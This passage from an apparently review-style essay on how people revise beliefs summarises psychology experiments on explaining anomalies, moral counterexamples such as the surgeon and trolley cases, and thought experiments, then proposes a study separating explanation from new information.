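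Williams, Walker and Lombrozo, in *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*, also kept the information constant, but measured beliefs about the world. Their 275 participants had to work out how a university ranked students who took different courses. Most people assume that the student with the higher score ranks higher, or the one who scored further above the class average. The university instead ranked students by how far above average they scored relative to how widely scores in their class varied.

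For example, Sarah scores 85 in a class where the average is 79 and scores typically differ from it by 8 points. Tom scores 69 in a class where the average is 65 and the typical difference is 3. Sarah is 6 points above average, which is 0.75 typical differences, and Tom is 4 points above, which is 1.33. The university therefore ranks Tom higher, which is an anomaly for anyone who expected the higher score to win. (The article's figure gives these numbers with Sarah ranked higher, so it probably has the two typical differences swapped.)

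Participants studied five ranked pairs, spending 90 seconds on each pair. For some participants one pair was an anomaly, and for others four were. Half the participants explained each ranking in writing, and the rest wrote down whatever they were thinking. Before and after studying the pairs, all participants predicted the rankings of new pairs.

Among people who saw four anomalies, those who explained improved more at applying the correct principle than those who did not, by about 0.4 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistic). With one anomaly, explaining made no significant difference, and the trend was slightly in the other direction. Among people who did not explain, those who saw four anomalies did not improve significantly more than those who saw one.

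Explaining therefore seems to make people take contrary evidence more seriously, but only when there is enough of it. Williams and colleagues suggest that people who explain a single odd ranking may dismiss it as a clerical error. In the puzzles, people also saw a single contradiction, but they were instructed to accept it, so the puzzles may exaggerate how readily people give up a rule because of one exception.

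This experiment isolates the effect of explaining better than the others, since both groups saw the same evidence and spent the same time on it. But Williams and colleagues measured only whether people adopted a new ranking principle and applied it to new students, not whether they also changed related beliefs, such as beliefs about how to compare salaries in different cities.

### Conflicts between people's own beliefs

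If people revise their beliefs to make them coherent, they should do so even without new evidence. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested this with the principle that in matters of life and death you should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Most people strongly agree with this principle, but most also think a surgeon would be wrong to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others.

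In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories and then rated how much they agreed with the principle. Half of them read the story about the surgeon last, and the rest never read it. About six hours later, 67 participants returned and rated the principle again, on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to repeat an earlier answer. Among those who returned, people who had read about the surgeon agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay. Two thirds of the participants did not return, but their initial ratings did not differ significantly from those of the people who did.

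Nobody pointed out the conflict or offered an explanation, so people apparently adjusted one of their own beliefs to fit another. This revision was not necessarily excessive. Because the principle includes the word "always", a single exception contradicts it, so people had to revise either the principle or their judgment of the surgeon to be consistent. The story may also have taught them that "whatever is necessary" includes killing a patient for organs, which is a good reason to qualify the principle if they had never thought of such a case. The lower ratings could come from people who still accept the principle but now allow exceptions, as many participants did with rules in the puzzles.

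In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) also found that people answered two moral dilemmas more consistently when they judged them side by side. In both dilemmas, you can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing one death. Most people would divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one person, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it.

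People do not remove every conflict among their beliefs, though. Bascandziev, in *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, gave 575 people thought experiments that led them to contradict their earlier answers. They did not revise those answers on their own, but did so when the researcher asked them to reason about what the thought experiments implied or showed them an inference drawn from one. A drive for coherence therefore has little effect until people notice the conflict. The participants received no new data, so the prompts and the inference must have caused the revisions. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that an explanation from someone else changes beliefs without adding evidence, although an inference that reveals a conflict does not explain how it arose.

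### Separating explanation from information

The table shows what distinguished the groups in the five main studies, and which beliefs the researchers measured.

| Subject | What only one group did | Other beliefs measured | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Received facts and explanations | Theories they had not discussed | Two months |
| Vaccines | Read a vaccine's trial results | Effectiveness of other vaccines | Same session |
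| Zippers and snow | Tried to explain something | Own understanding of other topics | Same session |
| Ranking students | Explained the examples | None | Same session |
| The surgeon | Judged a case that conflicts with a principle | The principle | Six hours |

The studies that separate the effect of explaining from the effect of new information do not measure whether a change in one belief about the world spreads to others. In the studies that do measure this, people received new information, either alone or mixed with explanations. Changes spread further than strict minimalism allows, and in the vaccine study this happened without an explanation. None of these studies shows that an explanation makes a change spread further than the same facts would alone.

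An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same facts against a conspiracy theory and giving only some people an account of how the facts fit together. The researchers would then ask about theories that rest on similar evidence, theories that do not, real conspiracies, and subjects such as how snow forms. If people draw sound inferences, they should most doubt the theories with similar evidence. If they have lost confidence in general, they should also be less sure how snow forms. To test for a drive for coherence, the researchers could show half the participants a conflict between two of their other beliefs, without giving them new facts. They would then see whether only those participants revise one of the two beliefs.
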